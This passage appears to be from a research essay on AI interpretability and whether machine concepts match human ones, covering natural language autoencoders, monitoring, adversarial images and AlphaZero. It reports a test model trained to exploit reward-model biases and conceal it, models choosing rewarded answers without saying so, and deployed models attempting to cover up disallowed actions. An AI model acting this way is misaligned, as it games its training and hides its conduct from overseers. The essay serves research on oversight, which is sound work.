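A second experiment is more informative because the edit did not contain the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt gave a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number without mentioning the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description, and shifting the activation to match, made odd answers more common. This suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

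### Invented details and a hidden objective

Descriptions often contain false statements, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When the target processed a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and use other methods to check any conclusion that matters. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, because those can be checked against the text itself. Nobody knows how often descriptions are wrong about what the model is inferring or intending, and those are the claims that matter most for oversight.

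An auditing benchmark offers a more practical test, because the researchers know the correct answer. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

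AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. When the agents could search the original pretraining documents, though, they found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the natural language descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

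This success depended on choosing the right layer. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and the researchers trained the autoencoder there. When they trained autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the network, the resulting text described individual biases but did not mention reward models. Someone auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

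### Copies of the model under study

The verbalizer in the benchmark began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional paper. When it named the paper, the name may have come from the activation, from its own weights, or from both. The difference may not matter to an auditor looking for the cause. It matters more for the oversight argument, because a verbalizer that adds information from its own weights could describe concepts the target was not using at that moment.

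The method also does not depend on universality between models, because it starts from copies. If every large model encoded the world in its own unrelated way, a copy of each could still learn to describe that model's activations. People could then read all of the models even if no finding about one carried over to another. The descriptions therefore support the oversight argument more than the transfer argument.

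The researchers saw transfer only between versions of the same model. Autoencoders trained on an early version of a Claude model also appeared to work on other versions of it, though the researchers did not study this carefully. A different model needs its own pair, and training one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

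### Legibility and scale

It matters to a developer planning several models ahead whether this kind of reading will get easier or harder. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 counts against Olah's idea that weaker models are confused because they lack capacity. Cammarata adds that weak interpretability tools made the original network's late layers look worse than they were. He also forced layers down to very few neurons, and according to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), they seemed to remain interpretable, whereas a shortage of capacity should have made them harder to interpret.

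His evidence from language models is more preliminary. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

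Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and branched out. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call this an arbitrary mixture. But the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher examines and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against reading them as precise.

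They also depend on the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the neurons would look as tidy on gibberish, malicious prompts or invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a serious objection for safety, because the behaviour that overseers most need to anticipate may appear only on unusual inputs.

If Cammarata's estimates hold up, individual neurons stay about equally legible as models grow, which fits neither the rise nor the later fall in Olah's graph. The natural language autoencoders do not settle how legibility changes with scale. Of the three Claude models compared, Opus 4.6 had the descriptions that recovered the least variance, but they were the most informative on four of five tests. The three autoencoders also had different training budgets. All these language models learned largely from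 human writing, unlike the chess programs that taught themselves.

tsogt's November 2026 post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right. If so, developers could use a model they already trust to inspect one they don't, which would ease the worry that an AI auditor shares the faults of the model it audits. The post compares the task to a party game in which players describe a secret word using only 33 words. Players often succeed with "chocolate" or "salt", but their partners already know what chocolate is, whereas a weaker model may lack the concept it needs to recognise.

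Cheng and colleagues' swaps between language models have a similar limitation, because they involved only facts that the recipient already stored, whether or not it could recall them unaided. Their results make it plausible that a weaker model could interpret the knowledge it shares with a stronger one, but provide no evidence about whether it could interpret what only the stronger model has learned. Natural language autoencoders don't test this either, since the verbalizer is as large as its target. Researchers could test it by training a small model to describe a large model's activations and comparing the variance it recovers with what a full copy of the large model recovers.

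Weaker models can already help check these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to extract claims from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and check those claims against the input text. Haiku made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

### From mechanisms to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully. In December 2026 Lindsey explained why it now prioritises monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour. One reason is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who read only a model's output may therefore miss more of what led to it.

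The other main reason is that models have already misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a readable description of its activations can suggest an answer even if nobody understands the whole network.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had made a similar change over the previous year, and now judges methods by whether they succeed at a concrete task, such as uncovering a hidden goal. It changed partly because its own results were disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda and colleagues had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction was largely wrong. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful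 for discovering unexpected things in a model, and regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

Natural language autoencoders use about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so monitoring a whole transcript with them is still impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. According to Lindsey, some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models already rely on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

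## Where machine concepts and human concepts come apart

A tool that describes activations in English works only if the model's concepts have rough equivalents in human language. The best-known argument that they will is alignment researcher John Wentworth's case for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Why the world might favour certain concepts

Wentworth defines an abstraction as a short summary that keeps the information useful for predicting other things and drops the rest. A gas is the standard example. Collisions soon make the exact position of one molecule useless for predicting anything outside the container, but the temperature still helps predict a thermometer's reading or a piston's movement. Anyone who wants to predict the gas with little computation will therefore end up using something like temperature.

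Wentworth and David Lorell later gave this idea a mathematical form. Suppose you split 1,000 flips of a bent coin into two halves. If you know the coin's bias, you learn nothing more about the second half from the first. You can also estimate the bias closely from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a summary with both properties a natural latent.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the flips, but one uses a summary A and the other a summary B, and both are natural latents. Either half of the flips is enough to work out B. But the halves are independent given A, so B must be independent of itself given A, which is possible only if A determines B. By the same reasoning, B determines A, so the agents can translate between their concepts. With a real coin, A and B satisfy the conditions for natural latents approximately, and the conclusion also holds approximately.

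This result does not establish which human concepts are natural latents. A coin's bias is a natural latent, but nobody has shown that kindness or harm is one. Wentworth's 2020 post *Alignment by Default* considers what would follow if human values were a natural latent. A network that predicts large amounts of human data would benefit from a concept of human values, because values help to predict what people say and do. Developers could then train the network on examples of good behaviour. The examples would contain mistakes, but it might be easier for the network to use its existing concept than to learn a new one that fitted the mistakes.

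Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working. One danger is that the examples record what people approve of, and people can be wrong. With enough training, a network could match the examples better by predicting approval than by using its concept of values.

### How similar two minds have to be

The post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and a person who has never come across a laptop will not have a concept of one. A program with unlimited memory can list what to do in every situation, so it does not need abstractions.

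Systems with different goals can also develop different concepts, according to the post. It describes a game in which an agent moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 board and can flip squares between black and white. Agent A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Agent B scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the 4-by-4 block in the middle. If both need short programs, A will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "middle", even though they see the board in the same way. If the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

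A defender of the hypothesis replied that only the surroundings have to be similar for concepts to converge. Different senses slow convergence, but people acquired the concepts of infrared and radio waves as their abilities grew, even though they cannot see either. Different goals should not prevent convergence between systems with general-purpose abilities, because such systems need nearly all the natural abstractions at some point. Another commenter argued that if both agents in the board game play on the same board, A has to predict B's moves, so it will also need the concepts "rim" and "middle".

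The defender also said that it would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis if capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge. This makes the hypothesis testable, but mainly on systems more capable than today's. The reply also implies that a very capable system should have natural abstractions that people have not discovered yet, just as radio waves were once unknown. Many of the system's concepts could therefore be alien to its human overseers even if the hypothesis is true.

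Today's models provide little evidence about whether the structure of the world leads learning systems to human concepts. Most of them learn from human text and from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for human eyes, so we would expect them to share many human concepts either way. We can learn more from systems that had no human examples, or that something pushed away from the examples people gave them.

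### Apples, toasters and mountains

Image classifiers usually label ordinary photographs the way people do. But an attacker can change a photograph of an apple so slightly that people barely notice, and a classifier will label it a toaster with high confidence. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these range from 0 to 1, and a classifier's score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts each number by 8/255, about 3% of its range, in the direction that raises the score, the score increases by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.02. Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in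 them too.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes adversarial examples to a subtle mismatch between how people classify objects and how a network learns to classify them from pixels and labels. Ordinary tests miss the mismatch because people and the network agree on most images. An attacker finds it by searching for images on which they disagree.

An attack designed for one network often works on others but has no comparable effect on people. This supports the transfer argument, since the networks evidently have something in common. But it counts against the oversight argument, because people lack what the networks share.

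To bring machine concepts closer to human ones, Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated some features of human vision. People see objects from many distances, and their eyes constantly make small movements. So the researchers gave the network each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with added noise and small random shifts.

They also combined the predictions of several layers, because when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers often still detect a dog. Their combining rule, CrossMax, stops any single layer from dominating. Against a standard set of attacks, the network correctly classified about 72% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and about 48% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

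Many of the changes that fooled the new network also made sense to people. The May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes.

The post uses this case to argue for a weaker alternative to Wentworth's view. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both needed to swim fast. But that shape also depended on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different. Similarly, learners come to share concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and their concepts may diverge when these differ. On this view, a network can learn a human-like concept of a mountain from photographs, but only if its design also makes it classify images consistently at different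 scales.

Later tests weaken that last step. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the network's randomness and CrossMax had mainly made successful attacks harder to find. They created attack images using a version of the network with a simple average in place of CrossMax, averaging over many random variations of the input, and then tested those images on the full network. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on 100 CIFAR-10 test images and from 48% to 14% on 100 CIFAR-100 test images. These figures are from a corrected version, after Fort found a bug in the first that allowed larger changes to the images than the rules permitted.

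Some of the successful changes, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, still made sense to people, but others did not. Training on several resolutions made some of the network's mistakes more human-like without removing the alien ones. This undermines the post's claim that the new network's concepts matched human ones dramatically better. It supports the more general claim that concepts can seem shared until a stronger search reveals where they differ, as happened here. An overseer who tests whether a model shares a human concept has the same problem, because a weak search may miss the disagreements.

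### A concept of goodness

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to morality. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a general concept of good during training. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should remain reliable when more depends on it, and handing important decisions to AI systems would be less dangerous. If it is only convergent, the model may agree with people about what is good in nearly every ordinary case but disagree when someone optimises hard against the concept. The post leaves open which is true.

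Differences between machine and human concepts matter more under stronger optimisation. A model that answers everyday moral questions needs to agree with people only on everyday cases. But if developers use its judgements as the reward for training a second model, that training searches for whatever the first model rates most highly, much as an attacker searches for the image that a classifier rates most like a toaster. The second model could learn to produce answers that score very well but that no person would call good.

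Several commenters questioned the distinction between natural and convergent concepts. One argued that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, are nearly universal. If so, concepts that arise from these pressures would be shared so widely that it would matter little whether we called them natural or convergent. But the same commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, except perhaps for a system that needs to predict people.

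Another commenter pointed to evolutionary explanations of morality, in which moral instincts are adaptations for intelligent primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures would then share the concept of good, while intelligent insects that live in colonies might not. A language model did not evolve this way, but it learns from human writing and has to predict people's moral judgements to predict that text, which is a good reason to expect it to have the human concept in some form. Its version may still differ from the human one on questions that people have never discussed.

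### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It is therefore a better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis than models that learn from human text and photographs. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to read many human chess concepts from its activations. This suggests that the game itself favours those concepts, although a successful probe does not prove that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

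In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues used a four-step method to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not.

1. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered in the same positions, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the two.
2. They tested whether each direction could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was strongly present, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.
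3. They tested for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept directions that the first set could reproduce better.
4. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. This is good evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's internals that was missing from human games, but the sample is small, and practice with this style of puzzle could explain part of the improvement.

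It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned alien concepts. Grandmasters may already understand a pattern that is missing from human games but consider the moves it suggests too risky. The puzzles also measured whether players found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could explain them. A player could improve just by becoming more willing to give up a piece for a long-term advantage, which is already a familiar idea in chess.

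The selection also limits the study's evidence about concepts that people cannot learn. Schut and colleagues discarded every direction that a weaker network failed to learn, and those are the ones people are most likely to fail to learn too. Their result shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable, but not what share. It supports Olah's hope that people can understand abstractions like these with effort, though here it took considerable effort from some of the best players in the world. Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether a move is good. Someone overseeing an AI system's plan for a new drug or a company's finances might have to wait years to learn whether an unfamiliar concept had led the system to the right answer.

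### Whether convergence limits self-improvement

AlphaZero is also a useful test of Trask's argument that convergence should make us less afraid of self-improving AI. He argues that training gathers concepts that already exist in the world, and that new ones are probably rare because different networks keep finding the same ones. He compares a self-improving AI to an oil rig, which can get very efficient at extracting oil but cannot create more of it. He expects a temporary jump in capability as developers stop relearning the same concepts, followed by a plateau once they run out of new ones. He accepts that other safety problems would remain.

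The first difficulty is that different networks may find the same concepts because they learn from similar data, so their agreement tells us little about which concepts networks would learn from other data. Trask's suggestion that 99.99% of what training extracts is already known is an illustration, not a measurement.

Even a finite supply of concepts could take a system far beyond people. Chess has a finite number of positions, but AlphaZero went from random play to beating the strongest existing chess program after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Ability also depends on more than concepts, since two programs with identical chess concepts will differ in strength if one can search many more moves ahead. If Trask is right about the plateau, its height still matters, and we can't infer that height from convergence between today's models.

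### Yudkowsky on alien thought and on motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, expects AI thought to depart much further from human thought. In a 2022 essay he wrote that even GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was very likely thinking in ways that would not translate well into human terms. However, a commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* observed that Yudkowsky has seemed to reject the natural abstraction hypothesis in one place and partly accept it in another. The apparent partial acceptance is in a 2024 reply to Wentworth, where he expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours when they are used to predict the natural world, so that it might well have a recognisable concept of an electron. He expected less resemblance in concepts about what to do, and least in concepts that involve the AI's own workings.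 A human idea such as "easy to understand" might have no counterpart.

The 2022 claim fits poorly with Cammarata's mostly legible neurons and with the success of natural language autoencoders. The 2024 version is harder to test. Moving facts between models involves predictive knowledge, where Yudkowsky also expects agreement. Some evidence concerns concepts that guide action, such as the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 planned in advance, but writing a couplet is a very human task. Yudkowsky is most worried about systems that would be far more capable than people and might learn mainly from their own experience, and none of these models is that kind of system.

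Yudkowsky's main worry would remain even if an AI had exactly our concepts, because understanding what people want is different from wanting it. He often compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants. People now understand this, yet many use contraception. In the same way, an AI could know precisely what its developers meant by "good" and pursue something else. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point, that people understand both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic.

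Finding a concept of human values inside a model is weak evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic's test model with the hidden objective, for example, had learned about biases in reward models and used that knowledge to exploit them. This is consistent with *Alignment by Default*, in which Wentworth assumed that developers would still have to train the network to act on its concept of values.
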